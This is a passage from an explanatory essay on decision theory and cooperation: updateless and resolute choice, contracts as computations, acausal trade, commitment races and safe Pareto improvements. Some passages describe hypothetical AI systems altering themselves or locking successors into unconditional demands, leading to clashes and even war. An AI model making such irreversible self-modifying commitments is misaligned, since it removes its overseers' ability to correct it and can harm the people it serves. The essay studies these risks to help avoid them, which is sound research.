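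Gauthier also did not explain how an agent would come to constrain its own later choices. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) notes this omission and describes the idea that rational agents would adopt such a disposition as perhaps the most sceptically received part of his programme. Updateless choice needs no separate mechanism to constrain the agent, since the agent works out the best policy whenever it has to act, but it does require an agent that really chooses this way.

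Edward McClennen's idea of *resolute choice* comes from the study of decisions spread over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the general problem as a series of choices that serves a person badly even though each choice seems to serve that person's concerns well. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will later want to do and plans around it. A sophisticated Tanya knows that she would break the contract, so she looks for a way to lock in her cooperation or does without an agreement. A *resolute* Tanya plans to sign and cooperate, then does so because that was her plan.

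McClennen discusses this idea alongside Gauthier's in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (published online in 2009). McClennen's work doesn't always make clear whether resoluteness is an ability to bind oneself from within or a way of letting the past count in a present decision. Gauthier had given up several key points of his own theory by 1993, and then tried again to derive cooperation from rational choice within McClennen's framework.

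A resolute agent and an updateless agent can act differently if they made no plan beforehand. Suppose the driver found the traveller unconscious, read from the traveller's brain that they would pay the fare, and mentioned the price only in town. A resolute traveller has no plan to carry out, but an updateless traveller pays anyway, because that would have been the best policy. This difference disappears in an assurance contract, where signing gives everyone a chance to make a plan.

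### Is it irrational to keep the bargain?

Critics object that all these views address the wrong question. Nothing Tanya does after activation can undo the check or change what Cinque does. She can have 5 or 3, and she prefers 5. Perhaps it was rational for her to *become* someone who would take the 3, but it doesn't follow that taking it is rational.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle separates having a reason to intend an act from having a reason to do it. An eccentric billionaire offers a person a fortune for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin that causes a day's illness the following afternoon. The money depends only on the intention and arrives in the morning, before the time to drink. Some philosophers conclude that the intention is rational because it earns the money. Others doubt that a rational person could form it, knowing that there will be no reason to drink.

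MacIntosh questions what Gauthier's disposition to cooperate could be, and argues that cooperation can't be both voluntary and constrained. If the disposition is a psychological mechanism that Tanya can't revoke, it makes her cooperate without making it rational for her to do so. If it is a new set of preferences, cooperating may be rational, but only because she now prefers it, which means she is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

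One reply is to question why an agent should decide by what is best at the moment of action. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, observes that standard decision theory requires agents to evaluate their options from the present, and assesses such theories by how well the agents who follow them can expect to do. By that measure, agents that keep contracts do better wherever checks are good, getting 3 while contract-breakers get 1. A critic can answer that a contract-breaker does best of all, getting 5, when the checker passes it by mistake. The argument from success therefore depends on how reliable the check is.

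In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou surveys further arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. Some are arguments for not reconsidering. If Tanya settled the matter when she signed and has no reason to reopen it, she never compares 5 with 3. According to others, we should evaluate the procedure by which an agent deliberates, and it can be rational to act on a beneficial procedure even against one's present preferences. The arguments for not reconsidering seem weaker, because Tanya learns from activation that Cinque is likely to cooperate, and that would tempt a clever agent to reconsider.

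A recent proposal, Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, concedes more to the critics. It treats updatelessness as a way of cooperating with one's past self. Everyone agrees that binding oneself in advance can be beneficial. Schmied suggests committing, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. A hitchhiker who has made this commitment pays in town while still thinking that paying is irrational in the ordinary sense. Schmied compares this to deciding at night to get up early, which can get a person out of bed in the morning even when they don't feel like it. Whether anyone could keep such a commitment when their life was at stake is an empirical question.

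Schmied tests the idea on a case adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times has left someone two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box means hours of cleaning up glitter. The left-hand box is empty if the predictor expected the person to take it, and otherwise holds a bomb. The person sees a bomb. Someone whose policy is to take the left-hand box even when it holds a bomb will almost always find it empty and avoid the cleaning. An updateless agent who accepts the tiny risk of a prediction error therefore takes the box with the bomb and burns to death. MacAskill regards this as a decisive objection to theories that recommend taking it, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has called the recommendation insane.

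One can share their reaction and still keep contracts. The person facing the bomb would be far better off abandoning the policy, and by then has received nothing from it. A signer whose partner also cooperates has already benefited from her policy, and ends up with 3 instead of the 1 she would have received without a contract. She can end up worse off than without a contract only if a mistaken check pairs her with a cheat, which leaves her with 0.

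Dai objected that Schmied gives up the word "rational" before anyone has ruled out a theory on which agents do what is rational at all times. Schmied doesn't consider the framing the final truth either, and offers it mainly to persuade people who find updateless choice absurd. The disagreement could still matter to a checker. If Tanya believes keeping the contract is irrational, she has a reason to look for a way out once it activates, and a checker who can follow her reasoning may find that reason and refuse to pass her.

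## Can the contract itself decide what each party does?

So far the terms of the contract have been fixed in advance, usually as "both cooperate", and each party has needed a policy of carrying them out. Vladimir Nesov proposes instead that the contract be a small computation that decides what to do in each situation. The parties give it some influence over their behaviour before they know what it will decide.

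The parties can choose a contract for its general properties, such as treating them equally, but they must decide whether to follow it before they see what it tells them to do. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two farms, and the farmer who escapes can spend 1 to save the other 3. The contract is a program that works out who should help whom. If both farmers always follow it, each gains 3 half the time and loses 1 half the time, for an average gain of 1. If they follow it only when it benefits them, the farmer who escapes never helps, and neither gains anything.

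The farmer who escapes is in the same position as the agent in counterfactual mugging who has seen the coin land heads. An updateless agent pays in that position. A contract can lead several agents to do the same, because the same computation runs for each of them and can take all their situations into account together.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract that Tanya and Cinque both follow sets both of their moves. Tanya is tempted to defect because she can't change Cinque's move, but the contract can specify any of the four cells in the table. If it is designed to maximize the total payoff, it specifies mutual cooperation, which yields 6, compared with 5 if only one player defects and 2 if both do.

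The contract's instructions also need to depend on who is following it. If only Tanya is, an instruction to cooperate leaves her with 0. Nesov calls a contract an *adjudicator* if it is an agent in its own right, aware of its followers' circumstances. He notes that such a contract decides better if it knows how much influence it has.

His everyday examples are laws, social norms, moral principles and deontological rules (which require or forbid certain acts whatever the consequences). Each covers a narrow part of life but applies to many people in the same way. They show that a shared rule can coordinate strangers. They are weaker evidence that people will follow a rule against their own interests, because courts enforce laws and neighbours shun those who break norms. Most people who promised to cooperate in Charness's prisoner's dilemma broke their promise, although presumably they all knew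 the rule that people should keep promises.

### Why it doesn't matter who runs it

A sceptic in the online discussion objected that a small program is no easier to trust than the large agent that builds it and gives it power. The agent could have built it for any reason, so one would still have to understand the agent.

Nesov replied that the result of a computation depends only on the computation. The sum of 23 and 17 is 40 no matter who works it out, why they do it, or whether they get it right. Similarly, an agent's reasons for running a contract determine whether the contract has any influence in a given place, but not which policy it arrives at.

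Tanya can therefore know the contract thoroughly without knowing much about Cinque, or even about herself. The contract doesn't need a detailed model of them either, because it controls only one aspect of what they do. Delegating to small, readable programs had the same advantage, but in that case an arena enforced the programs' output. Without an arena, Tanya can work out what the contract prescribes for Cinque and still not know whether he will do it.

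### Following an adviser

The AI researcher Richard Ngo arrived at a similar idea from a different problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, only one move counts as cheating, and a contract can name it, but most joint projects involve long sequences of actions, with many chances to gain a little at the other party's expense. Suppose Tanya and Cinque open a shop together. They can agree not to steal from the till, but they may not think to forbid taking the pleasant shifts or quietly building a customer list for a future shop of their own.

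Ngo suggests that they agree on an adviser instead: "if you follow the advice of person Z then I will too". Z should be someone both consider highly moral, neutral and competent. Z will advise against cheating, so the agreement covers even forms of cheating that neither of them foresaw. They don't need access to Z, because each can work out what Z would say.

This last feature makes the arrangement easy to set up, but it also lets the parties disagree about what Z would decide. Tanya has an interest in concluding that Z would let her have the customer list, and Cinque has an interest in concluding the opposite. Even if both are honest, they may imagine Z differently. Checking Cinque's commitment also becomes harder, because the check has to establish that he will follow Z in situations nobody has described, not just that he will cooperate once.

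Ngo's formula is also an "I will if you will" promise, which two people can keep either by both following Z or by both ignoring it. An assurance contract rules out the second by making Z's advice binding once both have signed.

If the parties can't say much to each other, they need a Z that both will think of independently, even if another Z would give better advice. Such a choice is called a *Schelling point*, after Thomas Schelling. Ngo suggests that two people of the same religion use its central figure, such as Jesus or the Buddha. Z may also be a group, since people of different religions could follow whatever compromise their two figures would have reached.

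Ngo treats updateless choice as one way of picking Z, in which the parties keep forgetting information until they no longer know which of them they are. If Tanya doesn't know whether she is Tanya or Cinque, she expects a payoff of 3 from advising both to cooperate, 1 from advising both to defect, and 2.5 from advising one to cooperate and the other to defect, since she is then equally likely to get 5 or 0. She therefore advises both to cooperate.

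When the two parties are branches of one agent, their last common ancestor can serve as Z. In counterfactual mugging, this is the agent before the coin toss, who wants whoever sees heads to pay. Separate agents have no such ancestor, so they have to make sure they forget roughly the same things. If they could forget things in several orders, Ngo suggests trying them all and following the combined advice of the resulting council.

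Nesov's main amendment was that Z need not resemble the parties. It can be much smaller and easier to read than either of them, and may later grow more capable than they were when they adopted it. He also wants Z to remain one thing present in both places, with each instance having enough information about the other to stay coordinated. Otherwise it splits into Tanya's Z and Cinque's Z, which can diverge. A single Z would close the gap between two imagined advisers, if somebody can build it and both parties really run it.

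### Contracts without communication

Nesov also applies the idea to agents who can't communicate. *Acausal Trade*, a reference page, describes two agents who each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it. They may have no way of affecting each other and no direct evidence that the other exists. They can't rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement.

The idea grew out of Douglas Hofstadter's work on the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. He used the term *superrationality* for reasoning that assumes similar players will reason the same way. In one of his games, twenty strangers can each ask for a billion dollars, but a player gets the money only if nobody else asks. If they all follow the same rule, always asking means nobody wins, and the best rule is to ask with a probability of one in twenty. Exactly one player then asks about 38% of the time, which gives each player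 a nearly 2% chance of winning.

Hofstadter's players can rely on being alike, but acausal trade is supposed to work between agents with different minds and goals, so they need another way to find a common contract. Nesov suggests they would probably find it in an *algorithmic prior*, a starting assignment of weights to possible programs. He compares this to how a neural network finds useful patterns in its training data. The contract must then model its possible followers in enough detail to coordinate them, and they must be able to follow its computation, because they have no other way to learn the result.

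The instructions in this kind of assurance contract can depend on *how many* agents of a certain type would follow it, even though there are no signatures to count. Writing such instructions doesn't require knowing who those agents are or whether a particular agent is one of them.

Suppose Tanya will play one round against someone she can't observe, drawn from a population in which a share *s* follow the contract and the rest defect. Each follower gets 3*s* on average if the contract requires cooperation and 1 if it requires defection, so it should require cooperation when *s* is above one third.

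But a contract like this can't stop people who ignore it from benefiting. A defector gets 1 + 4*s*. If half the population follows the contract, a follower gets 1.5 and a defector gets 3. In an ordinary assurance contract, Tanya would have to sign to benefit from Cinque's cooperation. Here she benefits whether or not she follows the contract, unless her decision is tied to his.

### The sceptic's thousand dollars

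The discussion with the sceptic was mainly about whether anyone could know that such a tie exists. One comment describes two agents who each want something that the other can make more efficiently. Each can make what it wants for itself at half efficiency, for a payoff of 0.5, or make what the other wants at full efficiency. If each makes what the other wants, both get 1. An agent that seems certain to do its part and then doesn't gets 1.5, and its partner gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent has an incentive to mislead the other about what it will do.

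The sceptic asked Nesov to apply his theory to a concrete case. Late in its history, a civilisation is splitting into regions that can no longer affect one another. You learn that in a region that split off before you were born, a reliable predictor will give $1 million to charity if you burn $1,000, and only $1,000 if you don't. You care about charity. Should you burn the money, and what is the contract?

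Nesov answered that the contract is the fact that the predictor exists and you know about it. You can conclude from this fact alone that you should burn the money, and it also leads the predictor to donate the million. How you came to know it doesn't matter, because the example stipulates that you do. He conceded that talking about contracts adds little here and is more useful when the contract has to examine a situation and work out what to do.

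The stipulation makes the case easy. Suppose you would otherwise give the $1,000 to charity yourself, and you assign probability *e* to the predictor being real and never wrong. Burning the money brings charity $1,000,000*e* on average, and keeping it brings $1,000 + $1,000*e*, so burning is better if *e* is above about one in a thousand.

Without the stipulation, you would also have to consider a predictor who gives the million only if you *don't* burn the money. If the two predictors are equally likely, their offers cancel out and you should keep the money. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* notes that the same objection has been made to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is so large. Pascal did not consider rival gods with incompatible demands.

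The sceptic's harder question was how you could know that a giant, messy agent would follow the contract rather than let you waste your resources. Agents that can interact have chances to inspect what the other has proposed, or the program it has sent to act for it, but an acausal trade offers no such chances.

Nesov replied that this is for the contract to handle, and your part is to follow it. The contract can only coordinate people using an estimate of how many others will follow if it can make that estimate itself. If you make the estimate on its behalf, you should leave out what you know about your own situation, as people do when they choose rules without knowing whom the rules will favour. You only need to understand the class of agents that might follow the contract, not any particular agent. In practice you would give some influence to many contracts, so no single one would matter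 much. The sceptic found this too abstract and detached from particular cases.

The sceptic had reason to be dissatisfied, because Nesov explains which estimate the contract needs but not how to tell whether it is right. If the contract puts *s* at one half and the true figure is one in ten, Tanya gets 0.3 by following it when she could have had 1.4 by defecting. Reasoning about a whole class of agents avoids simulating each one, but the share that would comply still depends on the agents, and nobody can work it out from the contract.

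*Acausal Trade* addresses a similar worry, that an agent might back out at the last moment, by arguing that a sufficiently intelligent partner would have predicted this and refused to cooperate. Prediction then replaces the check, so it has to be accurate. Suppose Cinque cooperates if he predicts that Tanya will, and is right with probability *a*. Cooperating is worth 3*a* to Tanya and defecting is worth 5 − 4*a*, so she should cooperate only if *a* is above 5/7, or about 71%. When a check activated the contract for both players together, an accuracy above two thirds was enough. The requirement is stricter here because if Tanya cooperates and Cinque mispredicts her, she gets 0 instead of 1.

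Another comment in the discussion suggests a way to let agents inspect some commitments again. Some agents that are now too large to predict were once small, and a small agent could commit itself while others can still read it. A second agent that sees this commitment does its part, and the first agent, once it has grown, verifies that and does its own part in return. The drawback is that the small agent must commit itself before it knows much, so it may choose badly. Such a trade is also not acausal in the strict sense defended by a commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, which rules out even indirect information passing between the parties.

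Fully acausal trade may be impossible. A comment on *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* points out that nobody has a formal decision theory free of serious flaws, so nobody can yet derive such trades as the solution to a decision problem.

### Agreeing on the same contract

Martín Soto, who has worked on updateless decision theory, doubts that deferring to a distant shared contract can solve coordination problems in general. He thinks it may at best be a practical way for agents who are already fairly nice to get started. Before the parties can defer to the same contract, they must coordinate on which one to use.

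In the example of the two farmers, mismatched contracts can leave one farmer worse off than having no contract. Suppose Tanya's contract requires help whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses, and Cinque's requires it only when the helper loses nothing. Both contracts treat the farmers equally, and both farmers obey them. Tanya helps when her farm escapes the storm, but Cinque doesn't help when his does, so on average she loses 0.5 and he gains 1.5.

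Nesov answered that niceness is irrelevant and that contracts describe coordination once it is established. A contract that is itself an agent can then maintain that coordination as circumstances change. He largely conceded Soto's point by saying that the central question, which a theory of coordination still has to answer, is how agents should establish coordination in the first place.

The objection is weaker when the parties can communicate. Tanya and Cinque can name a contract, read it together and use the check to confirm that both will follow only that contract. They may still disagree about which contract to name, since an adviser who suits Tanya may not suit Cinque. Ngo hoped that parties would make only symmetric commitments, but Soto pointed out that they could also race to commit to accepting or rejecting that restriction.

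## Who sets the terms, and what happens if parties race to commit first?

Tanya and Cinque could bind themselves to bargains other than equal cooperation. Suppose Cinque drafts a contract under which she always cooperates and he defects with probability *q*. He could press the same bargain on her with a unilateral proof of his program. If both sign, he gets 3 + 2*q* on average and she gets 3(1 − *q*). She gains by signing as long as *q* is below two thirds, because she gets only 1 without a contract.

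Lopsided terms also reduce the combined payoff. Each time Cinque defects, he gains 2 and Tanya loses 3, so the total falls on average from 6 to 6 − *q*.

### The commitment folk theorem

Conditional commitments can support this contract as easily as the equal one. Kalai and colleagues proved that every two-player game with finitely many actions has a set of voluntary commitment devices whose equilibria can produce every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives both players at least what they can secure alone. A pair is feasible if some lottery over the game's outcomes produces it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can secure 1 by defecting. The equilibria therefore include the equal contract, every lopsided contract with *q* up to two thirds in either player's favour, and many wasteful outcomes, down to mutual defection.

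Their proof shows how two people who don't trust each other can carry out a lottery. Each player submits a contract, along with a number between 0 and 1 and a fallback action. If the contracts differ, both players take their fallback actions. If the contracts match, the random draw is the fractional part of the sum of the two numbers, a rule fixed in advance. Suppose that under the contract, Cinque defects if the draw is below 0.5. If Tanya submits 0.7 and Cinque submits 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the draw is 0.3, so he defects.

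Cinque can't rig the draw if Tanya picks her number at random, because the result is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever number he submits. This matters in a game played once, where no one can tell from a single defection whether he defected with the agreed probability or a higher one. He also can't gain by submitting a different contract, because Tanya would then defect.

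The joint draw also lets these devices achieve more than the program equilibria in Tennenholtz's original paper, where each program randomises separately. In one example from Kalai and colleagues, players who randomise separately can get at most 3.125 each with equal payoffs, while a joint lottery gives them 5 each.

But the theorem doesn't determine which of these equilibria the players will reach. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, regard this as a general limit of such theorems. To agree on one outcome, the players may first have to agree on what would happen without a deal. In the prisoner's dilemma this is easy because nearly everyone accepts that the players would defect, but the players still have to choose among the contracts that beat mutual defection.

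Kalai and colleagues suggest that it may be desirable to offer only devices that lead to efficient or "fair" outcomes. If the office where Tanya and Cinque sign offers only the equal contract, they can't sign Cinque's draft. This works where somebody controls which contracts are offered and both parties accept that person's idea of fairness, but it doesn't help when people write their own commitments.

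### Incompatible contracts

Suppose Tanya and Cinque each draft a contract with *q* at one half in their own favour. Either contract would give its author 4 and the other party 1.5. If each signs only their own, neither contract activates, both players defect and both get 1. Each would have done better under the other's contract, with a payoff of 1.5.

This can happen even if neither party is foolish. If Tanya thinks Cinque will insist on his contract with probability *r*, insisting on hers is worth 4 − 3*r* and signing his is worth 1 + *r*/2, so she should insist unless *r* is above 6/7. Two people who each see more than a 1 in 7 chance that the other will give way will therefore both insist.

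The ability to read each other's programs doesn't rule this out. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) demonstrate this with a scheduling problem in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Two people let AI assistants choose one of three times for a meeting. The first time is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second reverses this, and the third is worth 1 to both. If the assistants pick different times, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

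Each person thinks the other has probably submitted a flexible program, one that requests its owner's favourite time but accepts the other person's if the other program never changes its request. The best reply to a flexible program is an inflexible one, so both people submit inflexible programs and they never meet.

A coin toss can settle some disputes of this kind. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two parents who both want custody of a child. Each parent puts the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. One parent gets custody if the numbers match, and the other does if they don't. A parent who picks at random has an even chance of getting custody, whatever the other parent does.

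A coin toss between Tanya's contract and Cinque's would give each 2.75 on average, and the equal contract would give each 3. But if each is confident that the other will back down, each expects 4 and will turn down both compromises.

### The commitment race

Cinque can improve his chances by making sure he can't back down. Suppose Tanya sees him bind himself to sign no contract but his own. She can now get 1.5 by signing it or 1 by refusing, so an updateful Tanya signs. If she had bound herself first, he would have given way. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, called this kind of contest a *commitment race*.

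Say that a player *grabs* by binding themselves to their own lopsided contract before learning what the other has done, and *waits* by holding off and responding to what the other has done. Suppose that two players who wait settle on the equal contract. The payoffs are then:

| | Cinque waits | Cinque grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanya waits** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 4 |
| **Tanya grabs** | 4, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

This has the structure of *Chicken*, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, unless the other driver has just done the same, in which case they crash.

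If Tanya thinks Cinque will grab with probability *b*, grabbing is worth 4 − 3*b* to her and waiting is worth 3 − 1.5*b*, so she does better by grabbing if *b* is below two thirds. In the equilibrium where both players choose at random, each grabs two thirds of the time. They clash in four cases out of nine, and each gets an average payoff of 2. Binding contracts have removed the temptation to defect on a cooperator, but the players can still lose half of what the contracts would have gained them because each is tempted to grab.

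Information can hurt people in a commitment race, although it usually helps them make decisions. Cinque has a reason to bind himself only because he expects Tanya to find out and adapt.

Kokotajlo points out that committing "first" depends on who adapts to whom, not necessarily on who commits earlier in time. An agent that predicts others well may discover another agent's commitment just by thinking about that agent, and then feel compelled to give way. An agent that notices this risk has a reason to bind itself before thinking further, but it then makes its most important commitments when it knows least.

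In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to resist and punish bullies. One counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, and the other if it exceeds the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard formulas for dividing the gains from a deal, but they sometimes give different answers. When the systems meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they go to war although each wanted only to avoid exploitation.

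A short delay in the check can have a similar effect. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two hypothetical AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If verifying the other's demand takes time, both may lock in 60% before either learns that the demands are incompatible.

Each party could instead promise to drop its demand if the other turns out to have made an incompatible one. But the other could exploit that promise by demanding a lot, so each may keep its demand unconditional.

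One critic of Kokotajlo's argument observed that a driver can defeat the steering wheel trick by wearing a blindfold, since a commitment achieves nothing if the other side can't see it. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is much like committing to act on what one already believes, so two blindfolded drivers may still crash. Tanya also can't blindfold herself completely, because an assurance contract depends on checking what both parties have signed, but she could use a check that shows only whether they signed the same contract.

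Another proposal tries to remove the advantage of committing quickly. Each commitment has a date on which it becomes final, and anyone who learns its content before then can cancel it, so Cinque would be unwise to show Tanya his demand early. A commitment may depend on another's final content only if it becomes final after the other does. The designer hopes this leaves only one race, at the beginning, when the parties set up the system. That is an improvement only if nobody has made binding commitments before then.

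Kokotajlo said he wasn't certain that commitment races would be a big problem. He later added that grabbing works only against people who give way, and that if many people resist, a grabber mostly gets into damaging fights. He also noted that kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it, even though most people would probably pay a ransom for a relative. This comparison is reassuring only for parties that are subject to something like a government.

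### Does updatelessness end the race?

An updateless Tanya seems able to resist a grab, because learning that Cinque has bound himself needn't change what she does. Yudkowsky argued that commitment races happen only between agents who, in some sense, act like idiots when they meet someone who appears committed. His example is the ultimatum game, in which two people can share $10 only if they agree on the split. If the other person demands $6 and Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average, so the other person would have done better to ask for $5.

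The same rule works for contracts. If Tanya signs Cinque's contract with probability *a* and otherwise lets it lapse, he gets *a*(3 + 2*q*) + (1 − *a*) on average. When *a* is at most 1/(1 + *q*), this is no more than the 3 he would get from the equal contract. If *q* is one half, she should sign slightly less than two thirds of the time. She then gets about 1.33 on average, compared with 1.5 if she always signed, but Cinque has no reason to prefer the lopsided contract if he knows her policy before he binds himself.

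If he doesn't know about her policy of refusing, or can't respond to it, her refusals leave her worse off and deter nobody. Participants in the online debate compare such a person to a rock with an ultimatum written on it. One of them suggests giving in to a demand only if the other party would have made it regardless of one's policy. This gives nobody a reason to make themselves unresponsive on purpose, at least in a first round. But someone who became unresponsive without foreseeing the benefit would still gain from it, and the same participant concedes that the race to commit first might return that way.

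Martín Soto argued in 2024 that updatelessness doesn't solve the problem, because an updateless agent chooses the policy that is best by its starting beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose Tanya starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that Cinque will grab. Her expected payoff is then 3.1 from grabbing and 2.55 from waiting, so her best policy is to grab and to ignore anything she later learns about him. If he starts with the same belief about her, both grab and get 1 each. If Tanya were updateful and learned of his commitment in time, she would sign his contract and get 1.5.

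Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents need not fear information, since they respond to it exactly as they would have wanted to in advance. Soto accepted this but said the problem remains, because the agent still has to decide in advance which of its future actions should depend on what it learns about others. If they depend on a lot of what it learns, others can exploit it, and if they depend on little, it may end up in a conflict it could have avoided. The right balance depends on what the others are like, which the agent doesn't yet know.

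Soto argued that an agent can't escape the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use, because that decision raises the same problem. If the decision depends on the information, others can exploit it. If it doesn't, the agent is again relying on its starting beliefs.

A commenter proposed a compromise in which agents are updateless about what they observe but not about what they work out by thinking. Thinking would then never hurt them, and Tanya would still keep a contract after seeing it activate. The drawback is that she would give in to a demand she had worked out in advance. Soto doubted that all agents would accept this drawback if some thought they could gain by refusing. He also doubted that there is a sharp line between observation and calculation.

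Soto thought it less likely than not that superintelligent AI systems would coordinate easily and avoid races to commit first, though some people expect sufficiently intelligent agents to find a solution. Smarter parties will find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to trick one another. He compared this with Go, where improving a program makes it better at beating humans but not at beating a copy of itself.

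Yudkowsky agreed that there is a structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties a solution should have. Wei Dai wrote that he had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress. Soto therefore seems right that updatelessness alone is not enough. Updatelessness explains how an agent can keep a contract or refuse an unfair one, but two updateless agents with different starting beliefs can still refuse each other's terms.

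Richard Ngo's hope that parties would accept only symmetric commitments faces the same difficulty because, as Soto noted, parties could also race to commit to rules about which commitments they accept. Cinque could bind himself first to ignore anyone who insists on symmetry, and an updateful Tanya who learned of this would again choose between payoffs of 1.5 and 1.

Symmetry settles the terms in the prisoner's dilemma used here, where the two players' payoffs mirror each other, but it may not in less regular games. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both treat the parties alike and can still give different terms, as they did for the two AI systems that went to war.

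### Capping what an unfair partner can gain

If Tanya and Cinque honestly disagree about what is fair, and each refuses every contract except the one they consider fair, they both get 1. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggests that they can still cooperate partially if each accepts a bargain that seems unfair only when the other side also does worse than it would have done under a fair one.

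His example is a prisoner's dilemma with four rounds and slightly different payoffs, in which full cooperation gives each player 12 and constant defection gives each 8. A player who considers 12 each fair should refuse a bargain that gives her 9 and the other player 14, even though 9 is more than she would get if both always defected. Accepting would reward the other player for demanding it. But she can accept 10 for herself and 11 for the other player, because the other player still gets less than the 12 he would have got from the fair split. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) develops this idea formally by giving each player a set of outcomes that the player doesn't regard as exploitation.

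In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed that each side get the amount that the *other* side considers fair for it. Suppose Tanya thinks both should get 3, while Cinque thinks the fair contract has *q* at 0.2, which would give him 3.4 and her 2.4. Under Armstrong's rule she gets 2.4 and he gets 3, so he gains nothing by claiming more than 3 for himself.

But he also loses nothing, while his claim reduces Tanya's payoff by 0.6. Critics worried that he might exaggerate out of spite, or threaten to exaggerate to get something else. Yudkowsky's version avoids this because each step away from fairness lowers the payoff of the person who insists on it. Some participants thought that agents who could read each other's code well would need only a tiny penalty.

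*To Boldly Code* (2024), a short piece of fiction, shows what such a penalty might look like between programs. Alice and Bob can't communicate, so their programs, AliceBot and BobBot, simulate a negotiation with each other. BobBot's standard of fairness slightly favours Bob, as if the two were splitting $100 and BobBot would let Alice have only $48.

AliceBot responds by capping Bob's gains too. If BobBot had let Alice have $50, Bob would also have got $50. Instead, each gets $47.98, which is the $48 offered to Alice minus a small penalty that gives both sides a reason to bring their standards closer together. Bob's bias costs him $2.02, and both lose about 4% of what they could have had. Armstrong's rule would have given Alice $48 and Bob $50, so Bob would have lost nothing by his bias.

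In the prisoner's dilemma, a similar rule would limit Cinque to the same 3(1 − *q*) that he offers Tanya. If he asked for a *q* of 0.1, both would get 2.7. He would then lose 0.3 by making this demand, instead of gaining 0.2.

The story makes demanding assumptions. Each program can read the other and predict what it will do, and neither gives in even when accepting the unfair offer would bring it more. The two standards of fairness are also close to each other. If BobBot had offered Alice the equivalent of $10, the same rule would have left each side with a little under $10. Soto also pointed out that, with such policies in general, the other side might respond to a cap by punishing any standard of fairness that differs from its own.

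What the parties lose when they fail to agree also matters. If a party can impose a 4% loss only by refusing a deal 4% of the time, and refusal means war, accepting an unfair peace may be better. A companion piece to the story suggests accepting such a peace and recovering the loss in later bargains, for example over trade.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Capping still requires a view of what is fair. Another approach leaves the parties' demands alone and reduces the harm if they clash. A *Pareto improvement* makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the *safe Pareto improvement* in 2022. It changes how the parties bargain without making any of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained.

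For example, two countries that would fight over a territory could tell their negotiators to hold a lottery instead, giving each country the same chance of winning as it would have in the war. Neither has to lower its demands or agree on a fair division, and both avoid the destruction. Settling a battle by single combat is a rough historical precedent.

Safe improvements are meant for games like Chicken, where the players may disagree about what would otherwise happen. One method is a *token game*, in which the players first bind themselves to act on the result, then privately write down their moves and reveal them together. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* studies token games and a simpler method, disarmament, in which players promise not to use certain actions.

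In an example from Sauerberg and Oesterheld, two drivers get 3 each if both swerve and −9 each if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. Without a promise from the first driver, the second would never concede, because swerving always gives the second driver more. But if the first driver promises to share the 8, both can gain from the concession.

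The drivers use this surplus to build a token game in which every payoff is half the original plus 2.5. If both swerve, each gets 4. If they crash, each gets −2 instead of −9. If only one swerves, that driver gets 3 and the other still gets 5. Because the same formula applies to every payoff, each driver's incentives are unchanged, so they should play the token game as they would have played the original. Neither can end up worse off than in the original.

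No token game of this kind can improve the contract race between Tanya and Cinque, even if they can pay each other. When both wait, they get 3 each, and no outcome of the dilemma has a higher total than 6, so the formula must leave the 3 unchanged. To avoid lowering the 4, it must either stretch the payoffs away from 3 or leave them as they are. Stretching would lower the 1.5 and the 1, so the only formula that makes nobody worse off leaves every payoff as it is.

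Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that players can get around such limits by selling an outsider a contract whose value depends on how the token game turns out. This makes a safe improvement possible in almost any game where the players' interests aren't completely opposed, but it requires an outsider who is willing to buy the contract.

### Renegotiating after a clash

The *renegotiation programs* proposed by DiGiovanni and colleagues change the outcome only when the parties' demands clash. The programs first work out what would happen if both sides stuck to their original demands. If those demands are incompatible, each program proposes an outcome better for both, and they carry it out if the proposals match. In the scheduling problem, two assistants that insisted on different times could fall back on the third.

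The parties might also disagree about the fallback, which would bring back the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which depends on the other party's program. If the sets overlap, a rule picks an outcome from the overlap that can't be improved for one party without hurting the other.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, each party does no worse by accepting a fallback that gives each of them at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. This is roughly what a party would get by conceding completely. Tanya can safely offer Cinque this much when they clash, because he would get at least as much by giving way to her, so the offer doesn't reward him for holding out.

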